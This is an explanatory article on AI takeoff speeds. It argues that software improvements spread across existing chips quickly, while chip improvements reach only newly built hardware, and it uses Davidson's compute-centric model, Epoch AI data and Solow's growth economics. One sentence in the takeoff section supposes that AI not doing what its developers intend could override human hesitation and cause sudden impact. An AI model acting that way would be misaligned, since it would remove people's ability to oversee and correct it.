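# Software progress in AI takeoff: why improvements that run on existing chips matter more as research speeds up

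## Takeoff speed, effective compute and the sources of AI progress

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes partly from better software, such as improved training algorithms, and partly from more and better computer chips. A better algorithm can run on chips already in data centres, whereas a better chip adds nothing until it is made and installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next training run, and that a more efficient way of running a model cuts their costs immediately. How much this difference between software and chips matters depends on how fast AI research is moving, so it is part of the wider debate about AI takeoff.

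### What takeoff means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it and surpassing humans. Takeoff speed is how long this takes. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures it as the time between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

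Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary place to start. A figure of 5% might reflect one isolated success, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% AI may already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so 20% of that labour is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses "takeoff" for a different period, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which Davidson expects to last less than a year.

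These endpoints concern what AI could do, which may be ahead of what it actually does. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effect on the world. Davidson guessed that capabilities takeoff would take about 3 years and that impact takeoff, measured from deployment in 20% of economic tasks to deployment in more than 95%, would take about 10. Impact may lag because new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. This assumes AI that does what its developers intend. AI that did not might override the hesitation, and its impact could then arrive very suddenly. Davidson expects impact to follow capability closely in AI research, because a laboratory that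 uses its own models to improve its own models has no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy. This exception matters because any feedback from better AI to faster AI research runs through those laboratories.

### Counting software and chips in one unit

Software here means everything that improves AI other than more or better chips: algorithms, training methods, data, scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in steps) and inference techniques, which are ways of running a trained model. Hardware contributes through the quality of each chip and through the number of chips. Researchers combine the lot into effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, relative to a base year:

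effective compute = software efficiency × performance per chip × number of chips

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and needs 100 days to train a model. If its current software efficiency is 1, it has 10,000 units of effective compute. Installing another 10,000 identical chips would double this to 20,000 units. Finding an algorithm that halves the computation the model requires would have the same effect, because it would raise software efficiency to 2. Either change would cut the training run to 50 days. Both together would give the developer 40,000 units and cut the run to 25 days.

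Because the three factors multiply, their yearly growth factors do too. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use yearly growth factors of 1.5× for chip performance per dollar, 2.5× for spending on chips and 3× for algorithms. Together these give 11.25× a year, which they round down to about 10×. Davidson uses the same accounting for the largest training run, but replaces chip quality and chip numbers with computation per dollar and dollars spent.

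The equivalence between software progress and extra compute works best for abilities that AI already has, where the only question is how much compute it takes to reach them again. It is looser for new abilities. Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. This assumption is convenient but may be false. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates efficiency, which is output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of tasks that it can do at all. Measuring progress as a single number obscures this distinction. Running twice as many copies of a model is useful, but it is not equivalent to having a better model. Tadepalli disputes the assumption in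 standard growth models that enough weak researchers always add up to one strong one, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Some of that data comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires the larger model to exist already, and it does not let developers train a more capable model than the teacher with the same compute the teacher used. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025)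 add that the inputs to training complement one another, so it is unsafe to extrapolate gains in one of them over many orders of magnitude.

Software efficiency may also depend on the amount of physical compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of computation) and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern holds generally, some measured software progress comes from building bigger computers and would stop on a fixed stock of chips. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and applying the result to frontier training runs means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

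### Training, running and experimenting

AI developers use training compute to create models, inference compute to run them, and experiment compute to test research ideas. A software improvement in one of these does not necessarily carry over to the others. More efficient training lets a developer build a more capable model on its existing chips, while more efficient inference lets those chips run more copies of an existing model. Once the copies are doing research, more efficient inference in effect enlarges the research staff. Tadepalli models this use of compute.

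The uses of compute can also partly substitute for one another. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on mathematics problems in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer short of training compute can therefore recover some performance by letting a smaller model think for longer. A count of raw computation can also miss changes in how much useful AI work it supports. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

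### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's numbers come from the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation that Epoch AI programmed. The first input is how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP. The second input is how many times larger that requirement is than the one for AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, though anything from 10 to 100 million seemed plausible. The remaining inputs are how fast investment rises, how steeply the returns to research diminish, and how much the tasks AI cannot yet do slow down the rest.

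The simulation then moves forward in small steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks that AI can perform. AI takes over those tasks in software research, hardware research and the general economy. As a result, software and chips improve faster, and a richer economy spends more on training. This makes the next training run larger than it would otherwise have been, so AI can perform more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

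A simplified calculation shows why this speeds up. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 − *x*, and as long as AI keeps pace on its own tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Abundant AI labour raises output further, up to a ceiling set by the tasks humans still do. Davidson's best guess about the strength of that bottleneck puts the ceiling at 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks thus multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64, so automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. For software research, the full model also includes the limited supply of compute for experiments, which slows progress.

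With best-guess inputs, crossing the gap took about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 years with it. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's own estimate, which allows for things the model leaves out, had a median of 3 years and a wider range of 0.3 to 20 years.

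This forecast is from 2023, and some of its inputs are out of date. Davidson deliberately assumed that software for training human-level AI had been doubling in efficiency only every 2.5 years, or about 1.3× a year, which is far below current estimates. Some people also consider the training requirement high; with a median of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. On the other hand, the model assumes no delay between developing an AI and deploying it, and it does not treat data as an input. Davidson thought such frictions would generally make takeoff about 30% longer. The three-year figure is probably best read as "years, not decades", and takeoff could be shorter or longer.

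### Current rates of growth

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is that software progress is cutting the compute needed to train a model to a given ability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho says this guess might change from one day to the next. The published estimates behind it come from two main methods. One is to find the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given ability and track how that minimum falls over time, as *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does. The other is to fit a statistical model of compute, ability and release date, as Ho and colleagues (2025) did in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* after placing many benchmarks on a common scale. For inference, *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score,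 which has fallen 5× to 10× a year. It isolates the contribution of algorithms by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI review | All training, including post-training | About 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× (2× to 50× across model families) |
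| MIRI | Catching up with an ability already reached | About 60× by weighted mean, 16× by median |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training at 10²³ FLOP, by extrapolation | 2.23× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | About 3× |

The estimates differ for several reasons. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate before anyone can trace a long trend, so researchers have only a few data points for each trend. In an example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this implies an absurd improvement of 5¹² times a year, or about 240 million times. The estimates also depend on the assumptions in the statistical models. Ho's earlier work assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date, and the researcher Parker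 Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower once one drops that assumption.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the concern about differences between laboratories, finding that the compute developers need for the same ability varies by up to 61×. Its estimate of overall algorithmic progress is much more modest, with gains shared across the industry totalling 7.5× while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an official summary, also gives a fairly cautious estimate of 2× to 6× a year. Several times a year still seems the most reasonable estimate, since quite different methods produce it, but conclusions should not depend heavily on the difference between 3× and 10×.

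Hardware growth is easier to measure than software progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The total stock of AI computing power, as opposed to new sales, tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of that year chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because installation takes time. Compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown faster than the stock, at 5× a year since 2020, as developers have used more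 chips for each run and trained for longer.

Much of the growth in the stock of computing power comes from buying more chips. Performance per dollar has improved by only 1.49× a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, while even a cautious estimate of 3× a year for software implies a doubling in under eight months. Software is therefore improving faster than chips on nearly any of these estimates. But at 3× a year, software adds only about as much to effective compute as the growing stock of chips does. It adds much more only at something like Ho's estimate of 10× a year.

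## Why hardware improvements reach only newly built chips

Yearly growth rates don't show how long a gain takes to have its effect. A chip's performance is fixed when it is made, however good later designs become. The same is true of most machinery, and economists worked out the consequences long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### Embodied and disembodied improvement

An embodied improvement exists only in newly built equipment, while a disembodied improvement also raises the output of old equipment. A faster loom is embodied, because a mill has to buy the loom to benefit from it. A better way of organising the mill's shifts is disembodied, because it works with the looms the mill already has.

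The distinction goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 proposed what became the standard way of measuring how much technology contributes to economic growth. In his model, output is *y* = *zF*(*k*, *l*), where *k* is capital, *l* is labour and *z* is the state of technology. Since *z* multiplies everything else, better technology makes every machine more productive, including machines that are decades old. In *Investment and Technical Progress*, Solow (1960) instead assumed that new technology could affect production only through new equipment. *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001) quotes his complaint that in the earlier approach "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress". In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, Solow (2001) gave the example of jet engines, which could not raise productivity until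 airlines bought jet aircraft.

Greenwood and Jovanovic write the 1960 model as an equation for how the stock of capital changes over time:

d*k*/d*t* = *iq* − *δk*

Here *i* is investment, *δ* is the rate at which equipment wears out, and *q* is the amount of effective equipment that a unit of investment buys with current technology. The equation multiplies *q* by *i*, so if nobody invests, a rise in *q* has no effect. This holds whether machines get better or cheaper. Solow shows that the two cases look the same in economic aggregates, and in both, society benefits only as far as it invests. For AI, a chip with twice the performance at the old price and a manufacturing method that halves the price of the old chip both double performance per dollar, but neither helps a developer that buys no chips.

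All the chips in operation at a given time, whatever their age, make up the installed base. If it contains three generations of chips, effective compute is

*A* × (*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + *n*₃*q*₃)

where *A* is software efficiency, each *n* is the number of chips of one generation and each *q* is the performance of a chip of that generation. Doubling *A* doubles the total. Designing a fourth generation with twice the performance of the third adds a new term, *n*₄*q*₄, and on the day the engineers finish the design this term is zero because *n*₄ is zero.

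Real improvements don't always fit entirely into one kind or the other. New software takes some time to roll out, and some hardware improvements reach old equipment too. Solow had heard that chemical engineers design much of their technology so that existing plants can adopt it cheaply, and a data centre operator can fit better cooling around old chips. But nobody can change the circuits in a finished chip, so better chip designs and manufacturing processes are among the most purely embodied improvements.

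Improvements in AI chips also arrive unusually fast. The price of equipment in the postwar United States fell by about 4% a year relative to consumer goods, which Greenwood and Jovanovic take as a measure of embodied progress. At that rate, four-year-old equipment gives about 15% less per dollar than new equipment. The performance per dollar of AI chips has lately improved by 49% a year, so a four-year-old chip gives about 80% less than a new one. The age of the installed base therefore matters far more for AI than it did for most of the machinery Solow had in mind.

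Putting an embodied improvement to use is also expensive. Society pays to invent a technology once but to implement it for every user, and Greenwood and Jovanovic cite an estimate that implementation costs in the United States exceed research costs by about 20 to 1. The ratio may be higher for AI chips. Live in the Future's *OpenAI Designed Jalapeño in 9 Months. Google Took 3 Years for TPU* estimates that OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, cost $475 million to develop. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the computing hardware for a data centre with one gigawatt of server power costs about $30 billion, which is about 60 times Jalapeño's development cost.

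### A fixed number of chips

Suppose a developer has 10,000 identical chips and replaces the oldest quarter every year. Engineers finish a design with twice the performance, but the manufacturer needs another year to ship it in volume. The developer's total compute, relative to its starting level, then changes as follows.

| Years since the design was finished | Old chips | New chips | Total compute |
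|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 10,000 | 2 |

If new chips make up a share *f* of the base and each is *q* times as good as an old one, average quality is 1 + *f*(*q* − 1). With *q* = 2, this is 1 + *f*.

The new chips are twice as good from the start, but the developer waits five years for twice the compute. If it replaces chips evenly through each year, the extra computation it gets over the five years equals two years of its original capacity. It would have gotten five years' worth if the doubling had taken effect on the first day. The developer therefore loses 60% of the improvement's potential value over the period because of the hardware lag, which is the time between an improvement in chips and the point when improved chips make up a large part of the installed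 base.

The example assumes that the oldest chips are replaced first. If chips left service at random, as in the equation with *δ*, some of the new chips would be replaced too, and the new design would make up only 68% of the base after four years of shipments. But an even better design would probably be on sale well before the fifth year, and the developer would buy it for later replacements. Total compute would then rise further, although the base as a whole would always lag behind the best chip on the market.

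### From a design to a working chip

The one-year wait in the example stands for several steps, some of which have recently become much faster and others much slower.

The first step is to design the chip. According to Live in the Future, OpenAI took nine months to go from a blank schematic to engineering samples of its Jalapeño chip, while Google took three years over its TPU, the AI chip it designs for its own data centres. Few companies starting from scratch could match OpenAI's nine months. OpenAI worked out the architecture, but its partner Broadcom, which had already built custom chips for Google, Meta and others, turned it into a physical layout. Broadcom had a library of tested circuits and an established route into production.

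When a chip's design is final, the designer sends it to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer makes photomasks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers one layer at a time. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes hundreds of sequential steps, any of which can introduce defects. *What a Chip Actually Looks Like*, an anonymous explainer, estimates that turning a blank wafer into a finished one takes about three months. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into individual chips and packages them, which for an AI chip includes connecting the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Another anonymous explainer, *How an ARM Chip Gets Made*, estimates that a new server processor takes about six to nine months to get from tape-out to a data centre. These are rough figures from weak sources, but they suggest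 that even a chip that needs no new factory takes at least half a year to reach a data centre after its design is final.

A new design also has to compete for production capacity. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the processor part of the chip. A designer that wants more processors can in principle outbid makers of phones and laptops, but there are hardly any other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, so extra supply of those has to come from new capacity.

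If an improvement depends on a new manufacturing process, the manufacturer may have to build a factory before it can make any of the improved chips. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives two to five years for building one, based on a quick search.

The chips then need a data centre to run in. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* estimates that building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most of the United States. For very large sites, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports times from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation. When Epoch AI dates a site from satellite images, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Installing chips in a building that is ready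 for them takes much less time. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which draws on weekly satellite monitoring of 138 projects, finds that data centre build times have fallen by five months overall, although this covers only projects that break ground. Sites are also growing, with the record power capacity of a single data centre doubling every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

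Getting electricity is now the slowest step in many places. Electrical Contractor reports that a developer in the United States waits an average of four years between asking for a grid connection and receiving power, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. During that time the utility studies the extra load, plans and builds lines and substations, buys equipment and obtains approvals.

Adding these durations together would overstate the delay, because much of the work overlaps. Developers start construction and apply for power long before they know exactly which chips they will install. Large sites also open in stages. Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete in September 2027, so its last halls could hold chips that were not yet on sale when the first hall opened. A developer can also replace old chips with new ones, which avoids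 the wait for a building and a grid connection but loses the old chips' output.

A better chip therefore probably takes about a year to go from finished design to volume shipments if existing factories can make it, and several years if it needs a new factory. Data center construction and power mostly limit how many chips the world can run. They delay a better design only when no existing or nearly finished data center is available for the new chips.

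### A growing installed base

The replacement example holds the number of chips fixed, which makes the lag look longer than it has recently been. If the number of chips instead doubles every year and nobody retires any, then one year after volume production starts, half the chips are new and average quality is already 1.5 times its former level. More generally, if the number of chips grows by a factor *G* each year and every added chip is of the new design, new chips make up 1 − 1/*Gᵗ* of the total after *t* years.

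The table compares average chip quality in three cases, each with a new chip twice as good as the old one. The years start when volume production begins, so they don't include the wait before it.

| Years of volume production | Fixed number, a quarter replaced yearly | 25% more chips each year, none retired | Twice as many chips each year, none retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
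| 2 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.94 |

Operators seem to keep old chips for a long time. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that Google has claimed to be running eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with the A100, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Keeping old chips lowers the average performance per chip but raises total compute, so it doesn't disadvantage the operator. In the doubling case, the world has three times its original compute after one year of volume production, compared with two times without the new design.

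Recent growth has been close to the fast case. On Epoch AI's figure, capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, so at least about 62% of today's capacity must come from chips added during that year. OpenAI's stock is younger still. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so at least three quarters of the later figure was less than a year old. Chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied most of it, though this estimate is partly an assumption. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that it assumes OpenAI's yearly additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time.

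The chips Nvidia sells do change quickly, though. By the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Blackwell had largely displaced the previous generation, and one new model, the B300, accounted for most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling. Google's chips show a similar pattern. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% and their total computing power doubled, which Epoch AI attributes to a shift to more powerful chips.

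At the current pace, a design that existing factories can make takes about a year to reach volume production and roughly another year to supply a large part of the world's compute. The total lag of about two years is well short of the five in the replacement example, but it is still a real delay. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had only recently begun shipping in autumn 2026, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. Almost none of the installed base could have benefited from Rubin by then, although the design already existed.

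The lag would lengthen if growth slowed, and the number of chips probably cannot keep growing this fast for long. AI chips took only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so their production could grow about eightfold by displacing other products, which would take three years at one doubling a year. After that, further growth would require more factories. Money is also a constraint. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and doubts that spending can keep growing this fast unless AI starts to speed up the whole economy.

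The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried very hard. It compares several growth rates, all expressed as continuous rates: 6% to 18% a year for the semiconductor industry's revenue, 14% to 29% for that of its largest contract manufacturer, TSMC, and mostly 20% to 45% for munitions production in the Second World War. If the number of factories could double in the time it takes to build one, production would grow by 14% to 35% a year. Davidson's central guess was 22%, which compounds to about 25% over a year, and he would have been surprised by a figure outside 10% to 40%. He says these comparisons are weak. For example, wartime governments could convert existing factories to make munitions, but existing factories can't be converted to make advanced chips.

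This estimate covers total chip production, so it is consistent with the recent boom in AI chips, which have been taking a growing share of that total. With growth of 25% a year and no retirements, a new design would need about three years of volume production to make up half of the installed base. The replacement example may therefore describe a mature industry better than the present one, and the length of the hardware lag during takeoff depends on which of the two the industry resembles by then.

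### Other ways round the lag

A developer can get more compute without waiting for new chips by obtaining existing chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic probably had a little over one million H100-equivalents a few months earlier, so the deal could have increased its compute by up to 30%. Epoch AI also found that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and having so few sellers may make large deals easier to arrange.

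This weakens the argument much more for an individual developer than for the world. Renting Colossus 1 gave Anthropic more compute, but took the same amount from xAI or its other potential customers. Renting has also become more expensive. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Because the rented chips already exist, a transfer increases *n* for one developer without changing *q*, and does not bring a better chip design into use any sooner.

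AI could also shorten the lag. Davidson expects AI to speed up chip design, raise the output of existing factories and help to build new ones. How much time this could save depends on the step. Design is mostly cognitive work, and Jalapeño suggests that it can already be quick. Making a wafer takes hundreds of physical steps, most of which have to happen in order. The four-year wait for electricity involves both cognitive and physical work. AI could presumably do a utility's load studies in days, but somebody still has to build the substation, and regulators may not want to work faster.

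If the number of chips is fixed, even saving a lot of time at the design stage would leave most of the lag in place. If the new chip in the replacement example shipped in volume as soon as engineers finished the design, the developer would reach twice its original compute after four years instead of five. Its extra computation over five years would rise from two years' worth of original capacity to three, compared with five from an immediate doubling. To do better, the developer would have to replace its chips faster, which means buying more each year and throwing away some that still work. AI that raised the output of chip factories would help more, because it would provide more new chips as well as making them available sooner.

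### The delay in the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model has a parameter for the delay between a chip's design and its commercial release because, as Davidson explains, manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade factories or build new ones. The best guess is one year. The lowest value is zero, for better designs that existing production lines can make almost immediately, and the highest is 2.5 years, the estimated time needed to build a factory.

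The one-year delay is meant as an average over improvements that need new factories and those that don't. The average is one year if two in five improvements need a new factory and take 2.5 years, while the rest take no time. Zero looks too optimistic, since production and packaging alone take months, and 2.5 years is towards the short end of the two-to-five-year range for factories. The parameter may therefore be somewhat low, though one year is a fair description of the delay for a typical new chip today.

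The model also treats annual chip production and the total stock of chips separately. The distinction matters mainly when production growth speeds up, because after a long period of constant growth the stock grows at the same rate as production. Suppose production has been growing by 25% a year, with no retirements, and then starts to double every year. In the first year of doubling, production grows by 100% but the stock grows by only 40%, because most of it was built in earlier years, when production was lower. The stock's growth rate then rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over the next three years, and takes several more to get close to 100%.

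Solow made the same point about machinery to explain why economists had found little evidence in the data of embodied progress, meaning new technology that requires new machines, though nobody doubted it was plausible. Embodiment works through changes in the average age of equipment, which barely changes when investment grows steadily. The data then look the same whether or not new technology requires new machines. For the same reason, steady past growth in AI compute is little evidence of how much the hardware lag would matter if chip progress suddenly accelerated.

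The *Takeoff speeds report* says that including the difference between chip production and the stock of chips makes takeoff slightly slower in the model. One reason may be that the assumed stock is small compared with production. To estimate the world's computing power, an input to the model, Davidson assumed that the stock of chips was twice a year's output. That ratio fits a stock that doubles every year, because the latest year's chips then make up half of the total. In the replacement example, the stock is four times a year's output. Longer-lived chips and slower growth would move the real ratio towards four, and old chips would then do more to delay the gains from better hardware.

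In an online comment, a reader asked Davidson whether the model had a further delay for making hundreds of thousands of chips and building a supercomputer from them. Davidson replied that it had no additional parameter, but that after the first delay it would still take months or years before the new chip made up a significant fraction of the world's computing power. The model tracks production and stock separately to capture this part of the lag.

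The reader also suggested that if hardware improved very quickly, building a chip factory could take longer than the model assumes, because its equipment suppliers might have to build new factories of their own. Davidson agreed and said that additional delays would make software more important relative to hardware during takeoff, but did not say by how much.

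## How fast a software improvement spreads to existing chips

Software improvements take time to put into use, and some take longer than others. A developer can try a better prompt the same afternoon, but a better method of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its abilities, has no effect until the developer has trained a new model with it. The formula for effective compute leaves out this delay. It multiplies every chip in operation by a single number for software efficiency, as if all of them benefited from an improvement immediately.

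### What has to happen first

| What changes | What the developer must do first | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| The code that runs a model, its prompts or its scaffolding | Test and install the new code | Hours to days |
| The skills or behaviour of an existing model | Train the model further | Days to weeks |
| The architecture or the pretraining method | Train a new model from the start | Months |

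The changes that spread fastest alter the model little or not at all. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, batching processes many users' requests together, and speculative decoding uses a small model to draft text that the large one checks. *The New Moore's Law*, an unsigned explainer, estimates that such techniques let the same model answer 5 to 10 times as many queries on the same chips. The source is weak, but the techniques are standard, and developers can use all of them on chips they already have.

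A better documented case is AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and Google reported that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the core calculations in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. These gains are small, but Google got them by changing the software on machines it already owned.

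Changing what a model has learned requires training. In a report for the research nonprofit Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own software research without more chips. They note that pretraining the most capable models takes several months of continuous work in large data centres. Fine-tuning, which follows pretraining, takes far less time, although developers now rely on it more than they used to.

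The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually exact figures for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In 2024 it pretrained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in a little under two months. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, took about 198 hours for a trial version and 80 hours for R1. The two runs, each on 512 chips, lasted about 12 days in total and used about 5% as much chip time as the pretraining.

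Training even a small model from scratch can take weeks. The AI company Hugging Face spent 24 days on 384 H100s training SmolLM3, a model released in July 2025 with less than a hundredth of V3's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But a new architecture doesn't always require training from scratch. In September 2025, DeepSeek changed an existing model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to earlier ones, so that it considered only the most relevant earlier words. This took further training on about 950 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 14.8 trillion for V3's pretraining. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor, and DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half on the day of the release.

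It is hard to tell how much software progress comes from each kind of change. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which found that a single innovation was often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in a particular domain, and occasionally a hundredfold increase. But if Ho is right in the Epoch AI review that most software progress comes from better data, then most of it reaches users only after a model has been trained on that data, and the typical delay would be weeks or months.

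### Copying a finished model

A trained model is a file that the developer can load onto all the suitable chips it has. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about a minute.

New technologies usually cost more to implement than to invent. Greenwood and Jovanovic put the cost of implementing technologies in the United States at about 20 times the cost of inventing them. Nearly all of the cost of producing an AI model, by contrast, comes before the first copy, in paying researchers, running experiments (many of which fail) and training. Each additional copy of the file costs almost nothing.

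Each copy of a model needs chips to run on, but the chips that trained the model are free for other work when training ends. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a developer with enough compute to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the AI compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A developer that trains a better model can upgrade all of its agents at about the same time, whereas a company with that many human employees would have to retrain each of them.

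### The retraining objection

The need to train new models is also a reason to doubt that software progress could become extremely fast. Even if AI does all of the research, a better training method can't produce better AI researchers until the developer has trained a new model with it. If training always takes three months, a developer that trains one generation after another can produce at most four a year, however good its AI researchers become.

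Eth and Davidson reply that developers can choose how long a training run lasts. With a more efficient method, a developer can train a better model in the same time, an equally good model in less time, or a somewhat better model in somewhat less time. In their example, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer uses a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. Developers currently tend to prefer the more capable model, but finishing early would be worth more to them if models became outdated within weeks.

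If the first run takes a time *T* and each later run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of runs stays below

*T* + *kT* + *k*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *k*)

If the first run takes two months, this limit is 20 months when *k* is 0.9 and 8 months when *k* is 0.75. The developer must be able to shorten its runs this way and still have enough efficiency gains left to make the AI better at research, which Eth and Davidson acknowledge may not be possible.

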